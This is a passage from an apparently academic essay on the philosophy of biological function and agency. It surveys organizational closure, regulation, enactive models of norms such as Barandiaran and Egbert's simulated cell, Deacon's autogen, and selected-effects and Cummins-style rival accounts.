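Two more constraints lie outside the set. The first is the glass flask that keeps the nutrient broth around the cell. The flask helps the cell make its parts, so an arrow runs from the flask into the triangle, but none runs back because the cell does nothing to maintain the glass. The second is green fluorescent protein, which absorbs blue light and gives off green. Suppose a biologist has given the cell a gene for this protein. The ribosome makes it, so an arrow runs from the triangle to the protein, but none runs back because nothing in the cell depends on the glow.

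The glow therefore has a purpose for the biologist but no function in the cell. The proteins that resist the fungus in the breeders' crop do have a function, because they help maintain the plant that makes them.

In a real cell, the triangle would be a small part of a larger network. Montévil and Mossio apply the term "closure" only to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints that biologists can identify. The heart and lungs depend on each other, for example, but the closed system is the whole organism. Nobody has a complete list of an organism's constraints, so Montévil and Mossio describe a full account of closure as something for biology to work towards.

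This leaves room for disagreement about what belongs on the list. Bich notes that Cusimano and Sterner, two critics of the account, doubt that there is a single correct way to identify constraints, and think that whether a system is closed may depend on what a biologist is trying to explain. The time scales make this worry more serious, because the same enzyme is a constraint at one scale and a product at another. Montévil and Mossio can reply that the process itself sets the relevant scale, because the duration of the enzyme's reaction doesn't depend on the biologist's interests. But someone still has to decide which processes to include and how finely to divide them.

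### What regulation adds

The triangle has all three constraints working all the time. Real cells can't sustain this, and in some cases it would kill them. Bich gives the example of *Synechococcus*, a bacterium that gets energy from sunlight and can also turn nitrogen from the air into a form it can use. Photosynthesis releases oxygen, which poisons the enzyme that captures nitrogen, so the cell uses an internal clock to separate the two processes, running photosynthesis by day and capturing nitrogen at night. A diagram of which parts build which others would leave out this timing, which the parts need in order to work together.

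Bich argues that closure alone is also too passive to explain how organisms change. Closure explains how an organism produces its parts but not how it adjusts what those parts do. A closed network can absorb some disturbances, for example by replacing damaged parts more quickly. But a bacterium that switches to a different food has to make different enzymes, and an embryo has to reorganize itself repeatedly.

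His solution is regulatory control, in which some constraints act on other constraints. The idea goes back to earlier joint work. Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015), in *Biological regulation*, described regulation as second-order control that lets an organism handle disturbances. Bich now thinks organisms need it even when nothing disturbs them, simply to coordinate their own activities. He sets four requirements for a regulatory constraint:

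- It changes the activity of other constraints instead of directly channelling the basic processes of metabolism.
- The system makes it, using other constraints.
- It responds to differences in conditions, and does different things accordingly.
- Its effects on other constraints help to maintain the system.

Bacteria regulate their supply of tryptophan, an amino acid, in this way. They can take it in from their surroundings or make it with five enzymes, whose genes sit together in the cell's DNA. A repressor protein can attach to the start of this stretch of DNA and stop the cell from reading it, but only after two tryptophan molecules have attached to the repressor. When tryptophan is plentiful, the repressor blocks the genes and the cell doesn't waste materials on the enzymes. When tryptophan is scarce, the repressor comes off the DNA and the cell starts making them.

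The cell's ribosomes make the repressor, but whether it blocks the genes at a given moment depends on how much tryptophan is present, not on the process that makes it. Bich says the regulator needs this local independence, because otherwise it would follow the state of the process it is supposed to control.

Regulation can also have several levels. When blood sugar rises, cells in a mammal's pancreas release insulin, which makes other cells take up more sugar and the liver store more of it. The nervous system in turn acts on the pancreas, and can trigger insulin release when the animal sees food, before its blood sugar rises.

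This resembles Bickhard's recursive self-maintenance, but Bich's second requirement adds that the system must make its own regulator. A thermostat regulates a boiler, but neither the boiler nor the house makes thermostats. So even if the thermostat helps preserve the house by keeping the pipes from freezing, it is a useful device and not a regulatory part of a self-maintaining system.

Regulation also changes Bich's view of an organism's goals. Mossio and Bich (2014) had argued that closure is enough for teleology, because constraints that maintain one another make the system's existence depend partly on its own activity. The system's goal is then whichever of its conditions of existence it helps to maintain. In *Organisational teleology 2.0*, Bich (2024) finds that basis too narrow and proposes regulatory control instead. He argues, more fully in *Biological Organization*, that with closure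 alone the parts only happen to do what keeps the system in existence, whereas a regulated organism does these things when they are needed and in a way that suits the circumstances.

This is an improvement because it marks a physical difference between a part that always does the same thing and one that responds to what is needed. But Bich also says regulatory constraints let the system "evaluate" its options, which is more than the example supports. The repressor changes shape when tryptophan attaches to it. Calling this an evaluation adds nothing to the chemical description unless the effect on the cell's survival already counts as better or worse for the cell.

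### From functions to agency

Most of the functions described so far concern processes inside an organism. Moreno and Mossio's 2015 book *Biological Autonomy* extends the account to what organisms do to their surroundings. The book begins with constraints and closure, uses them to explain norms and functions, and then turns to agency. Its central idea is autonomy. An autonomous system makes and maintains itself, sets its own goals and norms, and promotes the conditions for its existence by interacting with its environment.

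The account extends fairly easily to agency because a constraint can be part of an organism even when the process it channels takes place partly outside it. For example, *Escherichia coli* makes filaments that push it through water. Swimming brings the cell to sugar, which supplies the energy and materials for making more filaments. Swimming therefore has a function for the same reason that pumping blood does, although the loop passes through the environment.

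On this theory, as Virenque explains in *What is Agency?*, agency is the capacity to control such interactions purposively and functionally. The organism's own organization must make the behaviour possible, and the behaviour must help to maintain that organization. A seed benefits when the wind blows it onto good soil, but the wind caused the movement, so it is not the seed's action. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets both conditions. It also regulates its swimming as the sugar concentration changes.

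Agency in this sense doesn't require a mind. Moreno and Mossio want an account that covers bacteria as well as people, so they can't define an agent as something with beliefs and intentions. Their concept is therefore much broader than the usual philosophical one, in which an action is something a person does for a reason. Showing that a bacterium is an agent in their sense doesn't establish whether it has experiences or chooses anything.

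The account of agency excludes familiar machines for the same reason the definition of function does, which is that, as Bich points out, a tool isn't made to maintain itself. A living thing, by contrast, can serve others' goals as well as its own. Bakers use yeast to make bread rise, but the yeast also keeps itself alive.

Mossio and colleagues leave open whether something non-living could meet their conditions, though they say that every known example is alive. An artificial origin doesn't seem to be a permanent obstacle either. If chemists assembled a working bacterium from bottled ingredients, the chemists would have made its first ribosomes. But the cell would soon start making its own, and after enough growth and replacement nearly all its parts would meet C2. In contrast, a delivery robot that finds its own way and charges its own battery still gets its replacement wheels from a factory,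 so the wheels don't meet C2.

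## Enactive accounts: regulation, viability and habits as sources of norms

Nearly twenty years before Bich, writers in the enactive tradition had also found closure too passive and concluded that an organism's norms depend on regulation. Enactive accounts explain minds by what organisms do to keep themselves going.

Enactive accounts started from autopoiesis, or self-production, a term that the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own components, including a boundary, and those components keep the network running. A bacterium, for example, builds its own enzymes, ribosomes and membrane. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (García-Valdecasas, 2021) describes variations on this idea as the most widely cited attempts to explain purpose in organisms by self-organization and self-production.

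### From living or dying to better or worse

In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that autopoiesis isn't enough to explain norms, because a system either produces itself or it doesn't. A well-fed bacterium and one that will starve within the hour are both producing themselves, so by this standard they are doing equally well. Autopoiesis therefore distinguishes living systems from dead ones, but it can't account for being ill, being in danger or recovering from a mistake.

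Barandiaran and Egbert imagine a cell that bursts above 57°C, because its reactions then make waste faster than the waste can leave. Suppose the cell is at 55°C. It is safe if the water is cooling but will soon burst if the water is warming, even though it may be producing itself just as well in both cases.

Di Paolo used the term "adaptivity" for the ability to treat these two cases differently. When an adaptive system is close enough to the limits of its viability, it distinguishes changes that bring it nearer to a limit from changes that take it further away. It then acts to slow or reverse the dangerous ones. An adaptive cell at 55°C in warming water would swim somewhere cooler.

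An adaptive cell changes what it does as danger approaches, while it can still be saved. This is different from being tough. A thick wall might help a cell survive a hot spell, but the wall is equally thick whether the water is warming or cooling. Di Paolo thought adaptivity was how some of the states in which an organism is alive could be better or worse than others for the organism itself.

Enactive writers also stress precariousness, meaning that a system's processes would run down without one another. A cell's metabolism disperses without the membrane, and the membrane decays without metabolism. The stones of an arch also hold one another up, but a stone that falls out will last for centuries on the ground. An arch is therefore not precarious in this sense, and it doesn't have to do anything to preserve its parts.

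### Three conditions for agency

In 2009 Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde built adaptivity into a definition of agency. For them, an agent is a self-maintaining system that regulates its exchanges with its surroundings according to norms set by its own conditions of viability. It must meet three conditions:

- **Individuality:** the system's own activity distinguishes it from its surroundings, so an observer doesn't have to decide where it begins and ends.
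- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system alters its exchanges with its surroundings and doesn't just undergo them. A bird that tilts its wings in a gust meets this condition, but a leaf in the same gust does not.
- **Normativity:** the system regulates these exchanges in relation to a norm, so it can succeed or fail. A tremor in someone's hand comes from that person's own body, but it isn't an action, because the person isn't regulating it by any norm.

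A thermostat fails the first condition because people decided which pieces of metal and plastic make up the device. It also fails the third because its set point has nothing to do with the device's own viability.

The definition depends heavily on the phrase "according to". An organism might do what its survival requires by luck, or because something else made its behavior fit those requirements. Barandiaran and Egbert built their model to make the phrase precise.

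### A limit set by chemistry

Earlier modellers had drawn on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who described an animal by a few essential variables, such as its levels of food and water. The animal lives as long as these variables stay within certain limits. Barandiaran and Egbert found two faults in this approach. If crossing a limit means death, the animal can't go wrong and then recover. Modellers had also usually chosen the limits themselves, so their models couldn't show how an organism sets its own norms.

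Barandiaran and Egbert therefore simulated a cell so simple that two quantities describe its condition. [A] is the concentration of all the chemicals in its metabolism, taken together, and [F] is the concentration of food. Two units of A turn one unit of food into a third unit of A. This reaction can also run backwards, and A steadily decays into waste. With the reaction rates they chose, [A] changes at the rate:

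d[A]/dt = 0.5[F][A]² − 0.075[A]³ − [A]

The first term is growth, the second is the backward reaction and the third is decay. Growth depends on the square of [A] because it takes two units of A to make another. A cell with very little A therefore grows extremely slowly, and decay outpaces growth.

Suppose [F] stays at 1.4. If [A] is 1, the rate is 0.7 − 0.075 − 1, or −0.375, so the cell shrinks until nothing is left. If [A] is 3, the rate is 6.3 − 2.025 − 3, or +1.275, so the cell grows until [A] reaches 7.57, where gains and losses balance. The dividing line between dying and surviving is at [A] = 1.76. If [F] is below about 1.1, the cell dies however much A it starts with.

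The equation also shows how much food a depleted cell needs. Setting the rate to zero and dividing by [A] gives the break-even level:

[F] = 2/[A] + 0.15[A]

If [A] is 2, the cell breaks even when [F] is 1.3. If [A] has fallen to 1, [F] must be 2.15.

Barandiaran and Egbert divide the possible combinations of [A] and [F] into regions:

| Region | What happens to the cell |
|---|---|
| Viable | It survives if the food level stays the same |
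| Precarious | It dies if the food level stays the same, but more food could still save it |
| Terminal | It is alive, but its food supply can't rise fast enough to save it |
| Dead | It has no A left |

A terminal region might exist because the membrane lets food in only so fast.

The norm applies in the precarious region. For each point there, Barandiaran and Egbert calculate the smallest steady rise in food that would return the cell to the viable region before it becomes terminal. They call the map of these values the normative field. A cell with plenty of A but too little food has more time to recover, so a slow rise is enough. A cell short of both needs a much faster rise. The norm is therefore a matter of degree, and a cell can violate it and still recover.

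### Following the norm

The simulated cell can also swim towards food by running and tumbling, much as *Escherichia coli* does. A small random error sometimes makes it misjudge whether the food is increasing. Barandiaran and Egbert released three cells at different distances from the richest patch of food.

One cell began in the precarious region and twice moved the wrong way, but ended up in the viable region. Another drifted slightly away from the food, then turned and swam towards it too late and died. The remaining cell survived.

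Barandiaran and Egbert count behaviour as norm-following when its effect on the cell correlates positively with the normative field. In this model, that means the cell is getting more food when it needs more. Behaviour can therefore follow the norm and still fail. The dying cell was following its norm during its last swim, even though it had no chance of surviving.

It also separates what a cell needs from what it can achieve. Barandiaran and Egbert divide the precarious region into an "adaptive" part, where swimming can still bring the cell back to safety, and a "futile" part, where the cell will die whatever it does. A faster swimmer would have a larger adaptive region, although its metabolism would need just as much food.

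Barandiaran and Egbert chose the reaction rates, but the viability limit of 1.76 follows from the chemistry, whereas a householder can set a thermostat to any number. This is good evidence that a system's own dynamics can fix the kind of boundary the enactive account needs. It is weaker evidence that the boundary is a norm, because the equation has two stable states, one living and one dead, and nothing in it identifies either as the goal.

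The simulated cell isn't a full agent either. Barandiaran and Egbert concede that a single reaction may be too little to make a biological individual, and that the cell may lack interactional asymmetry, because its surroundings fully determine how it swims.

The more serious problem is that the norm has no influence on what the cell does. Barandiaran and Egbert accept this and call norms "virtual", because a norm consists of facts about what would happen to the cell under various conditions, and those facts don't cause the cell to do anything. Similarly, people ought to avoid a deadly dose of radiation, but our senses can't detect one, so the norm applies to us without guiding what we do.

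The cell's swimming responds to the food outside and not to [A], so it would swim the same way whether its metabolism was flourishing or failing. The behaviour fits the norm because more food is always good in this model, and Barandiaran and Egbert admit that such a system follows its norm blindly. In real bacteria, natural selection presumably produced this fit between behaviour and norm, which is awkward for an account meant to explain norms without evolutionary history.

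They propose to solve this by making the cell's swimming depend on [A], so that a failing metabolism changes how the cell moves. This is biologically plausible, since experiments have found many species of bacteria whose swimming depends on their metabolism.

### Habits that keep themselves going

Inside the viable region, the normative field is zero because the cell doesn't need to do anything. People who are fed, warm and healthy are in a similar position, yet they still fail in ways that mostly have nothing to do with staying alive, such as mispronouncing words or missing trains.

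In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama explain such failures by treating habits as self-maintaining. Acting on a habit strengthens the neural connections and muscles that support it, which makes the habit easier to repeat. They compare this to a river that deepens its own bed, which then channels more of the water. People also arrange their surroundings to suit their habits, as when a cook keeps the knives within reach.

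A single habit has only a very basic norm, which is to repeat itself. Barandiaran and Rama liken an isolated habit to a parasite. Nail-biting fits the comparison, since it keeps itself going without doing the person any good. They think a behavioural identity arises only when many habits depend on one another. Any one habit can then help or harm the rest, much as temperature can help or harm a cell.

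Norms arise from what the habits in the web presuppose about one another. Someone who reaches into a fridge presupposes that their legs will hold them and that their hand will close on the handle. If the hand closes too early, it fails to supply what the rest of the action needs. These norms are distinct from norms of survival and can even conflict with them. For example, smoking may help maintain a person's way of life by supporting their breaks at work and several friendships, even though it shortens their life.

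Barandiaran and Rama treat a goal as a temporary pull on behaviour that fades once the person satisfies it. They can't define a goal as whatever state a system settles into, because then no system could miss its goal, and the ultimate goal of every organism would be death.

On their account, behaviour is directed at a goal in this sense only if the goal shapes it from the start, the agent can adjust to disturbances and find a way round obstacles, and the outcome affects what the agent does next. An agent that succeeds moves on, while one that fails changes its technique, tries another method or gives up and turns to a different goal. A faulty washing machine that keeps running the same programme is repeating itself, but it isn't persisting towards a goal.

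Their main example is a mistake that the psychologist Jean Piaget discovered in infants between about 8 and 12 months old. An experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again.

Piaget thought the infant did not yet fully understand that objects exist independently of its own actions. The psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith proposed instead that the earlier reaches leave a memory in the motor system, which overrides the fading memory of where the toy went. This would explain why the error becomes more likely after more trials at A, and why infants do much better if they stand instead of sit while searching at B. Standing up changes how an infant moves, but it is unlikely to give the infant a new understanding of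 objects.

Following Thelen and Smith, Barandiaran and Rama describe the mistake as one in which looking towards B and moving towards A are not coordinated. The infant is subject to two norms at once. The reach satisfies the habit's norm of repeating itself but misses the goal of getting the toy. The failure also seems to matter to the infant. Immediately after searching in the wrong place, infants look more at the people around them, which suggests that they expected to find the toy.

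This is a good case of failure unrelated to survival, but it is less clear that the failure affects the maintenance of the infant's web of habits, which will easily survive one missed toy. Barandiaran and Rama reply that small goals serve larger ones, so failing at a small goal can lead to failure at larger ones and might eventually threaten the whole web. But they don't show how often this happens. They also note that repeating such errors may help infants develop more flexible behaviour, in which case failing to get the toy may be good for the web.

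The link between part and whole is therefore much looser for habits than for organs such as the heart. The proposal extends norms well beyond metabolism, which matters for whether a machine's goals can be its own. However, Barandiaran and Rama hold that an artefact's goals typically come from its designer or user.

### Deacon's autogen

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon doubts that mutual dependence is enough to make a real individual, because an observer might see a lasting pattern in a network of reactions that nothing holds together as a unit. He also thinks purpose requires something to hold back processes that would otherwise run down. His simplest theoretical example is the autogen, which combines two chemical processes.

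One process is reciprocal catalysis, in which two catalysts each speed up the other's production. Left alone, this process uses up the raw materials nearby, and the catalysts drift apart. The other process is self-assembly, in which molecules fit together to form a shell, as they do in many viruses. It stops when no loose molecules are left.

Suppose the catalysis also produces the molecules that form the shell. These molecules are most concentrated around the catalysts, so shells tend to form there and trap the catalysts inside. The shell stops the catalysts from drifting apart and cuts them off from fresh material before they have used it all up. If something breaks the shell, the catalysts spill out, react with the material around them and produce a new shell. Catalysis and shell formation thus each create the conditions the other needs and stop the other from running down.

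An autogen can therefore repair itself, but while its shell is intact, nothing happens inside it and, unlike a flame or an active bacterium, it needs no flow of energy to last. If Deacon is right that the autogen has a norm of its own, a system doesn't need to be active all the time to have one.

### How the models compare

In 2025, three researchers compared Barandiaran and Egbert's cell, Deacon's autogen and a physical system. They asked whether each system responds to what is better or worse for it now. Behaviour that merely happens to be useful, or is useful only because of past selection, wouldn't pass this test.

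The physical system came from experiments by Benjamin De Bari, James Dixon and their colleagues, who put metal beads in a thin layer of oil and applied a high voltage. The beads gather into a branching tree that reaches the edge of the dish. The tree repairs itself when damaged, moves towards sources of charge and changes shape to get past obstacles. As the tree forms, the system starts producing entropy much faster, which roughly means it uses up the available electrical energy more quickly.

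The researchers did not rank one model above the others, because each has strengths that another lacks. The enactive model explains most clearly where a norm comes from, but the cell's behaviour is not causally connected to that norm. The tree responds to its surroundings in more ways than the other two systems. However, it may only be moving towards states that use energy faster, and its survival may be a side effect of the voltage, the oil and the size of the dish.

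The autogen comes closest to joining the two sides, because the same arrangement holds the system together and directs its processes towards rebuilding it. But rebuilding is all it does. It can't search for raw materials, move away from danger, or adjust its own arrangement when that would help. The explanation of why it has a useful arrangement also relies on selection, since autogens that could rebuild themselves would become more common.

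The researchers suggest that an organism could follow its norms by proxy, by responding to something simple, such as a rise in food, that usually goes along with what it needs. For the norm to be the organism's own, the processes that keep the organism in existence would also have to direct this response. Barandiaran and Egbert's proposal to make swimming depend on metabolism would provide this connection, although the researchers knew of no description of a real organism that works this way.

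A proxy can also mislead, as saccharin misleads Bickhard's bacterium. Swimming towards the saccharin is a mistake only if the bacterium's norm is to get food, rather than to follow whatever its receptors detect.

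## Rival accounts: functions from selection history or from the observer

Natural selection gives a reason to think the bacterium's norm is to get food. Receptors that led its ancestors to sugar helped them leave more descendants, which is partly why bacteria have such receptors today. Saccharin played no part in that history. On the selected-effects account, the receptors are for finding sugar, and a bacterium that follows them to saccharin has gone wrong, whatever its metabolism is doing.

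Robert Cummins would see no need to settle whether the cell has made a mistake, because biologists can explain how it climbs a chemical gradient without knowing the answer. They work out what its receptors and filaments each contribute to the climb, and in his view having a function is just making such a contribution.

### Why the part is there

The selected-effects account grew out of Larry Wright's formula, under which the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z and Z results from X being there.

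Part of the formula's appeal was its brevity, since philosophers had become used to definitions at least six lines long, as Peter Godfrey-Smith remarks. The formula also excludes holding up glasses as a function of the nose, because that isn't why people have noses.

The difficulty with Wright's account is the word "because". In 1976 Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a leak in a hose carrying chlorine and passes out from the gas before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because of the leak, yet nobody would call releasing gas the leak's function. Wright also denied that "because X does Z" is short for "because things like X did Z in the past". Millikan (1989) objects, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, that he never explains how a truth about the present could cause something else to be the case at present.

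Natural selection solves this without requiring an effect to come before its cause, because a trait's effects in earlier generations explain why later generations have it. The philosopher Justin Garson gives the example of zebra stripes, which on the leading theory deter biting flies. Striped zebras left more offspring than plain ones because their stripes kept flies off, and so there are striped zebras today.

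In David Buller's version of the resulting definition, which is a standard one, a part has the function of producing an effect if, at some point in evolutionary history, selection favoured parts of that kind over alternatives because they produced that effect. Garson requires the selection to be recent, so that a part doesn't count as having a function it lost long ago.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, denies that selection explains why any organism has the parts it has. A zebra grows stripes because it inherited genes for stripes, and it would grow them whether or not they deterred anything. His own example is the contractile vacuole, which pumps excess water out of single-celled organisms in fresh water. Some of their relatives in the sea also have the vacuole, although they tend to lose water there. Cummins concludes that the processes that build vacuoles are insensitive to what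 vacuoles do, and that selection can eliminate organisms with a bad genetic plan but can't change the plan itself.

*Functional Analysis and Etiology* replies that a structure's function can help a species survive, and so help explain why its current members have the structure. Garson likewise claims only that selection partly explains why a trait still occurs in a population. The trait needn't be common, because selection can keep a trait at a low frequency, as in the ruff, a wading bird in which about 1 per cent of males look like females. Partly explaining why a trait persists seems enough for a theory of function. Cummins is right about how one zebra develops, but the genes it inherited are still in the population partly because of what stripes did for earlier zebras.

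### Defective parts and lucky benefits

Garson explains malfunction by arguing that a heart's function depends on its history, while its ability to pump depends on its present condition. A heart can therefore have the function of pumping even when it is unable to pump. He compares having a function to being an igneous rock, which also depends on how the thing formed.

Theories based only on present facts have more trouble here. They can identify pumping as what normal hearts do, but Millikan asks what puts abnormal hearts in the same category. Resemblance can't be the answer, since a piece of driftwood may look just like an oar without being one. Typical performance can't be the answer either, since most mating displays may fail to attract a mate, yet attracting one is still their function.

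Mossio and colleagues say that a stopped heart malfunctions because it belongs to a type that contributes to the body. They need to explain what makes the stopped heart a member of that type, and some critics think the answer will have to be historical.

Selection history also helps distinguish functions from lucky benefits. Adrenaline speeds up metabolism, which helps overweight people lose harmful fat, but Cummins points out that this isn't its function. A selected-effects theorist can explain why, assuming that adrenaline didn't spread because it helped people lose fat. An organizational theorist may have to count the effect as a secondary function, since the body makes adrenaline and the effect helps maintain the body. Cummins also mentions salmon that die as a result of reproducing. Their sex organs clearly have a function, which natural selection easily explains, but using those organs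 doesn't keep the salmon alive.

Millikan also argues more generally against defining purposes by what a thing is disposed to do. A mouse is disposed to run from cats, but not under water or just after swallowing cyanide, so the definition has to specify normal conditions. These can't be the conditions in which mice find themselves on average. If someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, the average conditions would be those of outer space, and the remaining mouse's main disposition under them would be to explode. Normal conditions can't be the ones that are best for mice either, because those would include a world without cats. Millikan concludes that they must be something like the conditions in which the dispositions of earlier mice helped them survive.

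Christensen and Bickhard could answer that their model needs no such standard, since experiments can find the range of conditions in which each process runs. But those experiments can show only when a system will keep going, not whether to blame the mouse or the water when a mouse fails to run from a cat.

### Artefacts, words and learned behaviour

Millikan's theory covers far more than organs. Roughly, a thing has F as its proper function if it meets one of these conditions:

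- It is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists because they did.
- It is the product of something that itself has the function of doing F, and that normally does so by making things of this kind.

Screwdrivers can meet the condition about copies, because people went on making them after earlier ones had turned screws. Words, customs and greeting rituals can meet it too. A child who says "thin" when she means "sin" has mispronounced "sin" rather than correctly pronounced "thin", even though she made the right sound for "thin".

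The condition about products allows new kinds of things to have functions. Suppose an inventor designs a can opener on an entirely new principle, and it has never opened a can. It isn't a copy of anything that worked, but Millikan holds that intentions have functions of their own, which match what people intend. The inventor's intention has the function of opening cans, and the device inherits that function.

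Millikan calls this a "derived proper function", a broader category than a derived norm because the producer needn't be an agent. For example, a cuttlefish may show a skin pattern that no cuttlefish has shown before. The pattern's function is to hide the animal, and it gets that function from the mechanism that produced it, without anyone intending it.

The difference between a thermostat and a heart therefore matters less to Millikan than to organizational theorists. In her view, the thermostat and the heart both have functions because of their histories. The thermostat's history includes people's purposes, but those purposes have a natural history too.

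Garson would drop the requirement that selected things be copied. Neurons don't reproduce, but some last longer than their neighbours because of what they do, and he thinks this is enough to give them new functions. He says the same of trial and error. If an infant keeps using a piercing cry because it brings its father sooner than a softer one, the cry acquires the function of attracting him. Machine training could create functions too, if it counts as selection of this kind.

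This may assign functions to too many things. On a beach, hard rocks outlast soft ones because of their hardness. But resisting erosion isn't what their hardness is for, and a hard rock that wears away hasn't malfunctioned. Garson means to exclude such cases by requiring the selection to take place "in a population". Organizational theorists can exclude the rocks more directly, because a rock does no work to keep itself in existence.

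### A double without a history

Suppose scattered molecules come together by coincidence to form an exact copy of you. Philosophers often call such a creature Swampman, after a story by Donald Davidson. The double's heart pumps as well as yours, but neither the heart nor anything that produced it has a history of selection. Millikan accepts that pumping therefore isn't the function of the double's heart. When the double scratches an itch, the scratching has no function either.

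She compares the double to fool's gold, which people who know what "gold" means have mistaken for gold. On her view, a complex structure that furthers its own survival is a sign of purpose, as litmus paper turning red is a sign of acid. The sign is reliable because nothing nearly as complex as the double has ever arisen without the right history. If such a double did appear, the sign would have misled us, so her case doesn't rest on the double being improbable.

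This shows that Millikan's position is consistent, but not that it is correct. We know fool's gold isn't gold because chemists found out what gold is made of, but whether functions depend on history is the point in dispute. Millikan also says the double falls under no norms, because none of its parts could be defective. But if the double's heart stopped an hour after the double appeared, it would die for the same physical reasons you would, and a surgeon could save it in the same way.

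Christensen and Bickhard's account applies to the double immediately, since its cells need blood as soon as they exist. Mossio and colleagues' account might apply only slightly later, because it requires the organization to help produce and maintain the heart, and at the first instant the organization has done neither.

Christensen and Bickhard use the double to argue that selected-effects functions are epiphenomenal, meaning that having one makes no causal difference. You have such functions and your double doesn't, but you would both behave in exactly the same way. They accept that remote causes can explain present things, and past selection did help to cause today's hearts. But they argue that if having a function consists in having a certain past, then having the function has no effects of its own.

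Selected-effects theorists can reply that this is true of many legitimate properties. Two people can be siblings even if no examination of how their bodies work would reveal it. Millikan suspects that people resist the idea that purposes depend on history because they model purpose on conscious intention and assume that we can tell what we intend by introspection. Philosophers such as Hilary Putnam have argued that what a person means by a word can depend on things outside that person's head. If so, what something is for might depend on its past.

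### Usefulness before selection

Christensen and Bickhard also argue that the selected-effects account is inconsistent. Selection favours a mutation only if the mutation is already useful to the organism that has it. Being useful is a way of being good, so they think selection presupposes the norms it is supposed to explain.

The natural reply is that selection requires only causes and effects. The first zebras with stripes had more foals because flies bit them less, and we can say so without adding that this was good for them. The stripes acquired a function later, after selection had favoured them. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it has the drawback that the first stripes had no function, however many flies they kept off.

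The related complaint about organization is harder to answer. Selection works on organisms that can already feed, grow and reproduce, so it can't be the source of organization in general. Earlier selection may have shaped the organisms that later selection works on, but Christensen and Bickhard reply that this doesn't explain what organization is or how it influences what gets selected.

They think the difference matters most for old parts with several jobs. If food shortages favour finches with longer beaks, "Why is it there?" and "What does it do?" have much the same answer. For a part that has had many uses over hundreds of millions of years, the answers differ. Godfrey-Smith accepts two concepts of function and resists attempts to unify them. Keeping both would let biologists ask both questions, but it wouldn't settle which concept, if either, supplies an organism's norms.

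### Functions without norms

Cummins thinks philosophers went wrong by trying to make functions explain why things are there. This works for artefacts such as sundials, which somebody made for a purpose. But if a piece of an ancient building fell onto a mosaic, and local people then used its shadow to tell the time for centuries, telling the time would become its function without being the reason it is there. No one put hearts in place either, so Cummins thinks their function explains what the larger system can do rather than why they are there.

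On his definition, a part x has the function of doing F in a system s, relative to an explanation A of how s is able to do G, when:

1. x is able to do F in s; and
2. A correctly explains how s can do G partly by citing x's ability to do F.

An assembly line can produce cars because each worker can do a simpler task and somebody has put the tasks in the right order. A worker may also be able to sing, but that doesn't help explain how the line produces cars. In the same way, "the heart functions as a pump" sounds right because we usually want to explain how the body transports food and oxygen.

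So the investigator's interest determines which capacity to explain, but not which parts produce it. Cummins differs here from Searle, who traces the heart's function to the value people place on life.

Cummins also argues against choosing one capacity in advance, as organizational accounts do with self-maintenance. If functions are contributions to an organism's "proper working order", we have to know what its functions are before we can say what counts as working properly. If they are contributions to survival, we still need a reason to call those contributions functions. If pigeons had no predators and so much food that flying only wasted energy, biologists would still explain how wings make flight possible, and Cummins thinks they would still call this a function of wings.

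Organizational theorists can answer that self-maintenance isn't an arbitrary choice, because the parts depend on it to exist. But they would probably have to deny that flying was still a function of those pigeons' wings.

The main objection to Cummins is that, on his account, any capacity of any system could ground functions. In his own example, every part of the circulatory system makes a sound, the sounds combine into a general noise, and the heart makes that noise throb. This explains how the system produces a throbbing noise, so it seems to follow that the heart's function is to throb.

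Cummins replies that such an explanation has little value, because the parts and the whole both make noises. Breaking a capacity down is illuminating when the parts' abilities are much simpler than the whole's and different in kind, so that the parts' organization explains most of the capacity. For example, a machine may be able to solve logic problems even though its parts can only store ones and zeros. Cummins admits that this is a matter of degree, which he calls "philosophically disappointing".

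The reply rules out trivial capacities but not harmful ones. A tumour spreads because some of its cells break loose, enter the blood and settle elsewhere. These simple steps are organized into a complicated result, so by Cummins's standard the cells have functions in spreading the tumour. He can accept this, because calling something a function in his sense doesn't imply that it ought to happen. The example is a serious objection only if functions must be normative.

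Many uses of "function" in biology don't seem to need selected effects. *Function without purpose*, by Amundson and Lauder, defends Cummins's concept of function against the view that biology needs only selected effects. Garson accepts that biologists sometimes use "function" for whatever activity a structure makes possible, such as the knee movement that a kneecap allows. In that sense, a crushed kneecap has changed and no longer allows the movement, but it isn't malfunctioning.

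Paul Sheldon Davies goes further and denies that nature contains norms for a theory of function to explain. He adopts Cummins's approach but limits it to systems organized in levels. As Mossio and colleagues note, he argues that a theory of function doesn't need to distinguish proper functions from accidental contributions.

Davies argues that selected-effects norms can't account for malfunction, which they are supposed to explain. Selection favoured hearts that could pump. If only things with the property that selection favoured have the function, a heart that can't pump doesn't have it, and so can't fail to perform it. He thinks such a heart looks like a failure to us because we have come to expect hearts to pump.

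Millikan's condition about products explains how a useless heart can belong with the others. The processes that build hearts in an embryo have the function of getting blood pumped, and they sometimes work in bad conditions and produce a heart that can't pump it. That heart still counts as their product, so it keeps the function. The condition doesn't explain why the success of earlier hearts sets a standard that this one *ought* to meet, but Garson doesn't claim that it does. He calls functions normative only in the sense that a part can have a function and fail to perform it, so he disagrees with Davies less than it seems.

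### Whether a norm must make a present difference

The charge of epiphenomenalism assumes that a norm must make a causal difference now. *Functions*, by Bigelow and Pargetter, describes how the same assumption can lead someone to deny that there are any functions. On that assumption, a function would have to be present and causally active, and nothing in a heart seems to fit that description except its ordinary physical properties.

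Bigelow and Pargetter hold that a function is a present tendency to improve the organism's chances of survival. Mossio and colleagues, following Peter McLaughlin, object that almost any effect would improve those chances in some possible situation, so every part would have an endless list of functions.

The organizational account meets the demand for a present difference in one sense. In Christensen and Bickhard's model of three processes, the norm consists of facts about the system as it is now, and those facts affect what happens next. But the shortage of one process stops the others, and the norm has no effect beyond that. Barandiaran and Egbert conceded as much when they called their simulated cell's norms "virtual".

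If a norm must also guide what the system does, most organizational norms don't qualify, and neither do historical ones. A bacterium's norms might qualify if its swimming responded to the state of its metabolism.

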